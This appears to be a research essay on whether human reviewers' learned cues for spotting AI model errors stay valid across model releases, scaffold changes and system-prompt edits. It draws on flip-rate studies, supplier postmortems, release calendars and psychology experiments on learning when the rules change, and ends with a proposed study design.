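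The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash changed much less. With the same prompt, only 2.3% of all grades went from right to wrong, or about 5% of the grades that 3.7 had got right. Both versions disagreed with the human grade about half the time, so fewer than one in twenty of 3.8's errors were new. A reviewer who knew exactly where 3.7 went wrong would have had very little to relearn. Google released the four versions from 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months. This suggests that frequent updates can be small, although small changes can add up over several releases.

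Not all of these flips are serious, because a grade of 2 counts as wrong if the human grade was 3. Yu and colleagues also reran the Gemini models three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed, but changes in individual grades could still have cancelled out.

Run-to-run variation is a much bigger problem with coding agents. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran each agent four times on 69 long programming tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once, which works out to 28 successful runs spread over 19 tasks. If a researcher picked one of those successes at random and compared it with another run of the unchanged agent on the same task, the other run would fail between 57% and 79% of the time, depending on how the successes were distributed across tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, which succeeded in 17.8% of runs and solved 24.6% of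 tasks at least once, the range is 14% to 36%.

Comparing single runs could therefore show a negative flip rate of 30% between two agents that were equally good at every task. To measure how an update changed a coding agent, researchers need to run each version several times on each task.

Some failures were the same across agents. In every run, every agent failed the same 38 of the 69 tasks, so a reviewer who expected failure on those would have been right whichever agent she was using. The agents also passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. A failed step is therefore a strong cue that the next will fail too, for a reviewer who knows how the previous step turned out. This cue may well remain useful after an update, since later steps build on earlier ones, but the figures don't include a comparison between old and new versions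 of the same agent.

### Whether the kinds of error change too

A reviewer may be able to cope with errors on different tasks if the errors are of a familiar kind. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten coding models long series of requests to change existing software. For every model, the most common first failure was that the agent did what the request asked but broke something that had worked before. These failures made up 37% to 55% of first failures, depending on the model.

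That helps a reviewer decide what to check within a change, but not which changes to check. The labels also came from language models, and the study compared different models at one point in time instead of following a product through its updates.

Other kinds of error have become less common. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), language models wrote annotations that software can use to prove that a program does what it should. Syntax errors caused 27% of GPT-4's attempts to fail, but only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The models come from different companies, so this isn't strictly an update. Still, anyone who had learned to treat clean syntax as a sign of good work would find that cue less useful with the newer model, because nearly all of its output has clean syntax, whether or not it is correct.

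Errors may also become confined to narrower subjects. *ProbeLLM* found tighter clusters of failures in newer GPT and Mistral models than in older ones, and one isolated cluster concerned hyperfine splitting, a small separation between an atom's energy levels. A reviewer might have learned from an older model to be careful with physics questions in general. If only a few specialised topics still cause errors, she will make many unnecessary checks, and those topics may come up too rarely for her to learn a more precise cue.

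Yu and colleagues looked at what went wrong when successive Gemini Flash models regressed. Under the simpler prompt, the most common error (31%) was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. Under the second prompt, which made the model grade each passage against a list of questions, the most common error (33%) was grading a slightly relevant passage as irrelevant. In another 18% of cases, the final grade contradicted the reasoning the model had just written. A reviewer who read the reasoning could notice this contradiction, so it might serve as an output cue.

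Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted only the new errors into kinds, and the researchers checked 50 of them by hand. The older versions' errors would have to be sorted the same way to find out whether the kinds of error and their proportions changed. If they did not, a reviewer could keep looking for the same faults.

### Following named cues across an update

Even a perfect count of negative flips would not be enough to decide between the first two views. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example involve time zones. The old version fails on 60 of these and on 40 of the other 800. The table compares it with two possible new versions, each with 70 errors, 45 of them negative flips.

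| | Errors in 200 time-zone tasks | Errors in 800 other tasks | Share of errors caught by checking only time-zone tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 (30%) | 40 (5%) | 60% |
| New version, cue preserved | 42 (21%) | 28 (3.5%) | 60% |
| New version, cue lost | 14 (7%) | 56 (7%) | 20% |

With the first successor, time-zone tasks are still six times as likely to go wrong as other tasks. Most of its errors are on tasks that used to succeed, but enough of them involve time zones that the reviewer's cue works as well as before. With the second successor, she would do just as well by checking a random fifth of the tasks. The tasks she skims are also more likely to go wrong than before, even though the second successor makes fewer errors overall.

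To decide between the two views, researchers would measure how much an update changes the validity of named cues that a person can see. They would list such cues for the old version, run both versions several times on the same tasks, and compare the error rates with and without each cue. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) offers one way to make the list, which is to show a language model examples of errors and ask what types of question are likely to cause them, with an instruction to avoid vague descriptions such as "complex". Experienced reviewers could add other cues.

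The researchers would need to settle the list of cues before they saw any results from the new version. They would also need fresh runs of the old version, because cues chosen for looking strong tend to look weaker the second time even if nothing has changed. Suppose errors were six times as likely when a cue was present in the runs used to choose it, but only four times as likely in fresh runs of the old version. A ratio of about four for the new version would then mean that the cue had carried over, while a ratio close to one would mean that it no longer predicted errors after the update.

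Researchers should include cues that an output is safe to accept as well as cues that it is suspect. For cues that an output is safe, the important figure is the new version's error rate on the tasks that reviewers have learned to skim.

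## What changes when the software around the model changes

Most comparisons between versions change the model and keep the prompts and surrounding software fixed, but suppliers also change the prompts and software around an unchanged model. A programmer may spend months reviewing the work of a model whose name stays the same while its supplier rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that the software gives the model), adds tools, or changes how much of a long session the model can see. Any of these changes can make the model's errors differ from the ones she has learned to expect.

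### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. These headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting.

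| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores measure how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra failed 37.3% of the games. But the gap between the two harnesses is at least 35 points at every effort level. The harness also affects how much the effort setting matters. Going from high to medium effort lowers the score by 16 points in the Standard harness and by 1.5 in the other.

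In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% in an earlier test of these two features. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra also suggest that these features raise scores.

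Someone who had watched Astra only in the Standard harness might reasonably have concluded that it gets lost in unfamiliar games, and would then have been far too cautious with it in the other harness.

Games whose rules a player has to discover depend heavily on memory, so this gap is probably near the top of the range. Scores on coding tasks tend to vary less, at least for strong models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results between 33.6% and 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only between 73.2% and 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Accuracy barely changed for two of the models, but the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

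### What each kind of change can break or repair

When old messages are dropped from the context, a model forgets what it has already tried. Compaction replaces those messages with a summary, which preserves some of that information but still loses detail. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex, its coding agent. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. A long session is therefore a cue for errors, but how reliably it predicts them depends on the software around the model. A supplier that improves its summaries weakens the cue without changing the model.

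Lowering a model's reasoning effort is most likely to cause errors on problems that take many steps. It can also prevent failures where the model thinks for so long that the user gives up. Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks.

**System prompt.** A new instruction can change both how answers look and whether they are right. Anthropic instructed Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A reviewer who had learned to distrust unusually long explanations would have seen fewer of them, whatever the quality of the code. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment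 in which a new system prompt alone lowered an agent's score by 2.3 points, while new tools raised it by 3.3 and long-term memory by 5.6.

**Tools.** A better search tool can stop an agent from overlooking a file, and a time limit can make it fail when a build is slow. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comparison, one scaffold stopped every command after 30 seconds, while the other two had no limit. Tools also affect what an agent does after a mistake. Tibo describes cases in which Codex failed to apply an edit, deleted the file and created it again. This works unless something interrupts the agent before it recreates the file. A reviewer who had seen a file lost this way would have reason to check for missing files, but a new version of the tool could make that check unnecessary.

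The hardware and software that serve the model can also cause errors, and these may have nothing to do with the task. In one fault that Anthropic found in 2025, the same prompt might succeed on one request and fail on the next, so users could not have predicted the errors from cues in the task.

### Equal scores, different failures

When the software around a model changes, its score can stay the same while it fails on different tasks. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper's code. Claude Opus 4.5 got 82.1% right in each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks.

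Each scaffold therefore had seven failures, but only one task failed in both. Chance alone would produce about that much overlap. Of the seven tasks that failed in CORE-Agent, one (14%) also failed in OpenCode, compared with six (19%) of the 32 that had succeeded in CORE-Agent. Memorising every failure in CORE-Agent would not have helped a reviewer predict the failures in OpenCode, even though the model had the same name and the same score in both.

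That result needs some discounting because the sample is small and each task was run only once, so some of the disagreement is probably run-to-run variation. Opus 4.5 also had its reasoning mode on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent. Finally, the scaffolds were designed separately, whereas an update usually changes only part of one.

Larger or broader comparisons point in the same direction. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds. The model solved 184 software issues in at least one scaffold, 147 in the best one, and only 52 in all five. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o completed between 6 and 10 of the same 15 customer-service tasks, depending on the scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 29,900 agent runs on nine benchmarks. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular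 tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. This result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 32% of the variation between success and failure to the task, 2.7% to the model and only 0.3% to the scaffold. The scaffold figure appears to measure how much better one scaffold does than another on average. If so, it doesn't show whether changing the scaffold changes which tasks fail. Two scaffolds that each solved half the tasks, but opposite halves, would give a figure of zero. The remaining 65% would include any such changes along with run-to-run variation, and the published percentages do not separate the two.

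The kinds of failure differed between scaffolds too. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort 56 failures by cause. In 14 of OpenCode's 20 failures, the agent timed out or gave up without an answer, which a reviewer could hardly miss. In 14 of CORE-Agent's 26, the agent chose the wrong measure or calculated it wrongly, producing a number that may have looked reasonable. A reviewer who moved from OpenCode to CORE-Agent would have had to check finished answers much more closely. However, part of this difference may come from the model, because GPT-5.4 accounted for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures.

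A reviewer can see whether an agent fixed the paper's code or replaced it, and this cue might still work after the scaffold changes. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the fault in the code and fixed it directly, but 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the code and wrote their own version. Answers based on a rewrite were thus almost seven times as likely to be wrong, and the gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches. But these figures pool all the scaffolds, so they do not show whether the cue was equally strong in each.

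### What suppliers found when users complained

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in how the company served its models. Together with Anthropic's later account of Claude Code, it gives an unusually detailed record of changes that occurred while the model name stayed the same.

| Change | Time in effect | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
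| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers (2025) | 30 days before the fix, longer on some platforms | Poorer answers, often for a whole conversation |
| An error corrupted the choice of words (2025) | 8 days | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious syntax errors |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next word (2025) | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | Inconsistent answers to the same prompt |
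| Lower default effort in Claude Code (2026) | 34 days | An agent that seemed less intelligent |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning (2026) | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Limits on the length of answers (2026) | 4 days | Shorter answers and worse code |

The 2025 routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic across servers, that share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so two colleagues using the same model on the same afternoon could see quite different error rates. While the fault lasted, a poor answer was also a sign that the next answer in that conversation would be poor.

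Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes, according to its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

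In 2026, too, users noticed the problems first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that their symptoms varied widely depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and human reviewers, automated code reviews and several kinds of test all missed it. For the 15 days the bug lasted, returning to a session after a break was probably a valid cue for errors in Claude Code. Someone who blamed the model for the errors would have learned the wrong lesson, since developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API had no such problem.

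Anthropic explained the change in reasoning effort in a dialog inside the product, and after complaints it added notices at startup and a more visible way to choose the setting. Most users still kept the lower default. The length limit arrived together with Opus 4.7, so a reviewer who noticed worse code that week could not have told whether the model or the prompt was responsible.

Sometimes no large change explains a perceived decline. Complaints about Codex increased around the release of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, although OpenAI saw nothing wrong in its own use of the product or in its main product metrics. Tibo reports that engineers then spent a week testing possible explanations. They found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They ruled out two months of prompt changes as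 a cause. They also found that more sessions were using compaction and that users were connecting more tools. A reviewer can thus change her own environment, for example by letting her sessions grow longer.

All these accounts come from the suppliers, and they cover only problems that drew enough complaints to prompt an investigation. Smaller changes may alter where errors occur without anyone writing about them.

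### A change of habit

The best-known early study of a model changing while its name stayed the same is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and its accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Many people took this as proof that the model had become worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test confused a change in habit with a loss of ability. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. The March model tended to call any number prime and the June model tended to call any number composite, so the March model looked very accurate and the June model very inaccurate. The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revision that added an equal number of composite numbers. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on that mixture, so the June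 model's 51% is consistent with the objection, but habit alone can't explain the March model's 84%.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do, but less to a reviewer, because she deals with what it actually does. Suppose a model screens 1,000 code changes, 100 of them faulty. Its supplier then edits the system prompt so that the model warns only when the evidence is strong. The model still distinguishes faulty changes from sound ones as well as before, and only its readiness to warn has changed. The numbers in the table are invented.

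| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 faulty changes | 90 | 50 |
| Warnings about the 900 sound changes | 180 | 15 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 190 | 65 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 67% | 23% |
| Share of "no problem" verdicts that are wrong | 1.4% | 5.3% |

The model now makes about a third as many mistakes. But a reviewer who has learned to doubt its warnings and accept its "no problem" verdicts lets through 50 faulty changes instead of 10. She also still questions warnings that have become fairly reliable. Both of her cues are out of date, even though the model is no less capable than before.

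### The data that are missing

Sheng and Lu studied negative flips caused by changing the model, not the scaffold or system prompt. The scaffold comparisons described here compare different products, so they don't show how many flips a software update causes. To measure that, researchers would have to run successive releases of one scaffold with the model version held fixed, repeat each task several times, and publish the results for every task.

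OpenAI did part of this during the Codex investigation, when its engineers tested every release of the command-line program from version 0.40 onwards. Tibo reports that version 0.45 performed as well as before on several evaluations while using about 10% fewer tokens. Equal total scores do not show whether the same tasks failed, as the CORE-Bench results demonstrate.

When a supplier changes the model and the scaffold together, researchers need to test all four combinations of old and new, because the effect of changing one depends on the other. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.6 got 100% of the CORE-Bench tasks right, but GPT-5.4 got only 51.3%. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.4 got 94.9% right with OpenAI's scaffold.

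To study reviewers' everyday work, researchers would need to record the system prompt, tools, effort setting and type of server for each output. They should also record how long the session had run, whether it had resumed after a break, and how often the scaffold had compacted it. They could then check whether a cue such as "long session" became more or less valid on the day the scaffold changed.

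## Whether a release cycle leaves enough cases to learn from

A reviewer learns where a model version fails from the errors she finds out about while using it. How many she finds out about depends on how long the version stays in use, how often it is wrong, and what share of its errors are discovered. The length of use is the easiest to establish, because suppliers announce their releases.

### The calendar since December 2025

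The table follows OpenAI's main models and leaves out smaller and specialised ones.

| Model | Release date | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | after November 4, 2026 | at least 62 |

Webtekno's Turkish news report *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* mentions the last release, but OpenAI's *Release*, a list of the company's launches up to November 4, does not.

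Anthropic has kept a similar pace. Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24 and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days later, on September 22. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) dates from September, and Anthropic's *Announcements* lists November 9 as the release date of Fable 5.2.

The intervals between releases are different for someone who stays with one line of models. GPT-5.6 Sol was the newest Sol for 75 days, until GPT-6 Sol replaced it on September 22. GPT-6.1 Sol followed seven days later. Suppliers also change prompts and tools between releases, so the whole system may stay the same for less time than the model does.

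### When a team actually switches

A release affects a reviewer only when her team starts using the new model, which for some users happens immediately. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 the default for its Free and Pro plans on its release day, June 30 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026), so anyone on those plans who left the setting alone switched that day.

Other releases need not lead users to switch models. The journalist Vrinda Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic still recommended starting with Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work. A team already using Opus 5.5 would have kept it if it took this advice. Access can also come in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 but didn't announce the rollout of GPT-6 to everyone on ChatGPT until October 7, 34 days later.

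Teams may also take a while to finish switching models. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), which appeared four weeks after Astra, has sections on adjusting prompts and preparing a workflow for production. If a team rewrites its prompts a few weeks after adopting a model, what the reviewer learned in those weeks may be partly out of date.

Teams can get more time with each model by skipping releases. A team that went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-6 Astra, switching on each release day, would have had 133 days with each of the first two. A reviewer who divides her work evenly between two suppliers' agents sees half as many cases from each as she would if she used only one.

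### What one reviewer sees in 42 weekdays

There were 42 weekdays from the release of Opus 5 to the day before Opus 5.5 was released. Suppose the programmer who distrusts time zones used Opus 5 throughout and reviewed 20 outputs a day, 840 in all. Suppose also that 84 of them involved time zones, a smaller share than in the earlier example, and that the error rates were still 20% with the cue and 3.3% without it. Then 5% of all the outputs were wrong.

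The table shows how many errors she would meet, and how many she would learn about if one in four were discovered. It also covers a system that is wrong only 1% of the time, with error rates of 4% when the cue is present and 0.67% when it is absent, so that the cue is equally strong.

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of outputs wrong: all errors | 16.8 | 25.2 |
| 5% of outputs wrong: discovered errors | 4.2 | 6.3 |
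| 1% of outputs wrong: all errors | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 1% of outputs wrong: discovered errors | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Four time-zone errors out of ten is a noticeable pattern. A tenth of her outputs involve time zones, so if the cue were worthless, she would expect only one such error and would see four or more about 1.3% of the time.

That is strong evidence if she already suspected time zones, but weaker if she is looking for any pattern. If she could notice 20 unrelated features, each present in a tenth of the outputs and none of them a valid cue, there is a 23% chance that at least one would appear in four or more of the ten errors. The real cue would, by chance, appear in three or fewer of the ten about 38% of the time.

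She already knows from programming that daylight saving is awkward, so one or two failures may be enough to convince her, and she is unlikely to suspect irrelevant cues such as a change being made on a Tuesday. The counts therefore understate how easily an expert can learn cues that make sense to her. They are a better guide to quirks of a particular model that nobody would have predicted.

With the more reliable system, she probably can't learn the cue from her own cases. She discovers about two errors, and there is a 43% chance that none of the errors she discovers or hears about involve time zones. But the cue is also less useful to her, because the system makes about 8 errors in the period instead of 42. Failing to learn it is a serious problem mainly where a single error can do great harm.

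The expected number of discovered errors with the cue is a simple product:

outputs per day × weekdays × share with the cue × error rate with the cue × share of errors discovered.

Halving the time between releases, the error rate or the share of errors she discovers would have the same effect on the count. The release calendar may well matter less than the other two, because the longest completed interval between OpenAI's main releases was 1.7 times the shortest, whereas the two error rates in the example differ by a factor of five, and discovering every error instead of one in four would quadruple the count. At the lower error rate, she would need 200 weekdays with one version, or about nine months, to discover four time-zone errors, which is longer than a team would get even by skipping every other release.

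If discovered errors take three weeks to surface, then before the next version arrives she hears only about those from the first 27 weekdays. This delay further reduces her count of time-zone errors, from 4.2 to 2.7. She hears about the rest when she is already using the new version, and she could easily blame it for the old version's mistakes.

### Pooling cases

Five colleagues who review similar work from the same system can pool their cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong and one error in four is discovered, together they would learn of 4.2 errors with the cue and 6.3 without it, the same numbers as one reviewer of the less reliable system. They would have to tell one another about the errors, and someone would have to notice what the errors had in common. Each reviewer would gain something closer to a rule than to an intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense, since she would not have seen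 most of the cases herself. A rule may work just as well for a cue as simple as time zones.

A reviewer working alone can pool cases across versions instead. Three successive versions of the more reliable system would give her 2.5 discovered errors with the cue and 3.8 without it. Pooling makes sense if the versions fail on much the same tasks, as Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash did in the relevance-grading study by Yu and colleagues.

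Combining a reviewer's records from several versions is misleading if the latest version has a different pattern of errors. Suppose the first two versions were wrong on 4% of outputs involving time zones and 0.67% of other outputs, but the third is wrong on 1% of both. Even if the reviewer learns of every error, her combined record will show error rates of 3.0% for time-zone outputs and 0.78% for the rest. Time-zone outputs will look almost four times as likely to be wrong, although in the version she is now using they are no riskier than the others. She could analyze each version separately, but she would again have only a handful of errors from each.

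### How people learn when the rules change

Psychologists have studied a simpler form of this problem, in which the relationship between a choice and its outcome changes without warning. They often describe learning by a rule of this form:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. A high rate lets a person abandon an old belief quickly, but it also makes her overreact to chance. In theory, her learning rate should be higher when the world is changing than when it is stable.

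Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people do this. Eighteen participants repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, and saw after every choice which colour had been correct. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.

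Participants gave recent outcomes more weight in the volatile phase, to about the same degree as the researchers' ideal statistical learner. After the 120 stable trials, the ideal learner estimated with little uncertainty that blue was correct 75% of the time. Fifteen trials after the colours swapped, its estimates were still too uncertain to show whether anything had changed. After another 25, its estimates were precise again, and it predicted further changes. These recovery times describe the ideal learner, not people, but it predicted participants' choices better than models with a fixed learning rate for each person.

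Later findings on learning rates are mixed. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults had lower learning rates in the volatile environment. They adapted by making more random choices, which let them discover what had changed. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, an animal study, describes the evidence on learning rates as equivocal.

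Studies agree more that people can adjust. In *Consistency within change*, 219 people moved a bucket to where they expected a particle to land. When its usual landing place changed, their learning rate rose immediately and levelled off again within a few trials. *Learning in a changing environment*, by Speekenbrink and Shanks, comes closer to the reviewer's task. In its three experiments, participants predicted outcomes from several cues whose validity shifted. They responded to both abrupt and gradual changes, and had good insight into what they had learned. If reviewers are similar, they should be able to say which cues they are using, and researchers could check those cues against a new version of the model.

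People's beliefs about the chance of a change also matter. Bleser, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior*, had 32 people use a high or low tone to predict whether a target would appear on the left or right. Each block had 80 trials, and the tone pointed to the correct side 70% of the time. In half the blocks, the tones' meanings reversed after 40 trials. Before each block, the researchers told participants either that the rule would stay the same or that it would change once. Half of these announcements were false.

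When the rule did change, participants who expected it to stay the same had a lower learning rate. When the rule stayed the same, those who expected a change made noisier and less accurate predictions. An unannounced update could slow a reviewer's learning in the same way, and a heavily advertised update that changes very little could make her predictions worse. The harm was limited, though. By the last third of the changed blocks, participants had largely adapted whatever they had been told, and at the end of a block they could correctly say 87% of the time whether the announcement had been true. In one analysis, people who expected no change seemed to begin adapting slightly earlier, perhaps because individual surprises distracted them less. When participants only had to react to the target instead of predicting it, the announcements had no significant effect in the main analyses.

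These results suggest that people can replace an outdated cue, as does the recovery of players after the update in the box-sorting game. A reviewer who handles 20 outputs a day sees 40 in two days, as many cases as the ideal learner needed. But the participants saw the outcome of every trial, and the outcomes they had to predict were common.

### Why a change is harder to detect when errors are rare

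In the volatile phase of Behrens and colleagues' experiment, each outcome changed the odds between two possible rules by a factor of four, because a given colour was correct 80% of the time under one rule and 20% under the other. A reviewer mostly sees outputs with no apparent fault, and each is weak evidence of whether the model has changed. Suppose she wants to know whether an update has reduced the error rate on time-zone tasks from 4% to the 0.67% of other tasks. A correct output shifts the odds by only 3.5%, even if she is certain it is correct. It takes about 41 correct outputs in a row to shift them as far as one trial did in the experiment. If the reduction were from 20% to 3.3%, eight would be enough.

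The next table shows how long she would take to realise that an update had completely fixed the time-zone errors. She sees two time-zone outputs a day and reaches that conclusion when her current run of outputs without a discovered error would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring at the old error rate.

| Old error rate with the cue | Share of errors discovered | Outputs needed | Weekdays |
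|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 14 | 7 |
| 20% | One in four | 59 | 30 |
| 4% | All | 74 | 37 |
| 4% | One in four | 299 | 150 |

In the last case, her supplier could replace the model three times before she had reason to give up the cue. Until then she makes unnecessary checks, which is a less serious mistake than missing an error.

The update is more dangerous if it adds errors to something she skims. Suppose access permissions also come up twice a day, and their error rate rises from almost nothing to 4%. If one error in four is discovered, she will hear about one every 50 weekdays on average, so the version may be replaced before she receives the first report. At an error rate of 20%, she would hear about one every ten weekdays. She would probably wait longer in both cases, because she is less likely to discover errors in work she skims.

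She can't solve this by choosing a better learning rate. If α is 0.1, a single error raises her estimate from 4% to nearly 14%, and she needs ten correct outputs to bring it back below 5%. Her estimate then depends mostly on whether she has seen an error lately. She could get a steadier estimate by averaging over more cases, but 100 time-zone outputs contain only about four errors at a 4% error rate, and the version changes before the 50 weekdays she needs to review them are over.

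People also misjudge how much to revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. In Massey and Wu (2005), *Detecting Regime Shifts*, participants watched a computer draw red and blue balls from a mostly red bin, knowing that it might switch to a mostly blue one at any point. They knew how much the bins differed and how likely a switch was, but they paid too much attention to the balls and too little to this information. They tended to react too little when a switch was likely and the bins had very different mixes of colours, and too much when a switch was unlikely and the mixes were similar.

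The correct probability that the bin has already switched can vary widely, even after the same draws. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If a blue ball is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue bin and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%, the probability is 17%. If a blue ball is nine times as likely to come from the blue bin and the chance of a switch is 20%, it is 96%. Someone who answers 60% in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* fitted the same account to 30 people doing a similar task.

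This suggests that a reviewer could be too quick to conclude from one memorable failure that a stable system has changed, and might be too slow to recognize a change from a run of clear failures after an update. The comparison is loose, because red and blue balls are equally informative, whereas a discovered error is far more informative than a clean output. The reviewer also has to guess how likely a change is, while the participants were told.

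Practice may not correct these mistakes, so a reviewer who has been through many updates could still miss the next one. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 rounds of the task, with ten draws in each. The bins and the chance of a switch stayed the same for each student, who learned after every round which bin had produced each ball. Average performance did not improve, and students got significantly better only in some of the conditions with the most informative colours. With an update every 60 days, a reviewer would need more than three years to see 20 of them, and few reviewers would learn so precisely what had changed each time.

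### The study that would answer the question

A limited search of preprints found no study that followed the same reviewers across a language-model update and measured which errors they caught, though one may exist. The nearest studies cover only part of this. The box-sorting game included an update but did not use a language model. The chat logs of people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 show how they wrote requests but not how they checked answers.

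*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares the ratings and comments that users of the chatbot app Character AI posted under successive versions. It does not track individual users, and a low rating shows that a user was unhappy, not that she misjudged an answer. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how people's beliefs about a system's errors develop, using a question-answering game based on machine translations. Fluent and intermediate speakers of the source language came to understand the errors better as they played repeatedly, but people with only basic knowledge struggled. Missing words and garbled sounds were the easiest signs to notice, and errors related to the topic were the hardest. This is good evidence that people can learn something about a real system's errors, at least if they know the subject, but the system did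 not change during the study.

Researchers could test this directly at a company that can keep an old version running. They would recruit perhaps 40 reviewers who had used that version for at least two months, then switch a randomly chosen half to the new version and the rest eight weeks later. Until then, both groups would do the same kind of work with the same prompts and scaffold, so that differences between them would be due to the update rather than to extra practice or a change in the work.

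The study would also need newcomers, programmers of similar skill who had never used the old version, with some starting on the old version and some on the new. If the experienced reviewers caught no more of the old version's errors than newcomers did, they had probably learned little that an update could make outdated. If they did better than newcomers on the old version but worse on the new one, their outdated cues were misleading them. If they did better on both, at least some of their knowledge had carried over.

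Independent auditors would have to check outputs whether or not the reviewer had accepted them, because otherwise nobody would know which errors she missed. They would also have to correct these errors without telling her, or the audit would give her feedback that she normally lacks. Researchers would record how closely she checked each output. They would also count the errors she discovered, so that they could measure how many discovered errors, as well as how many days, her recovery took.

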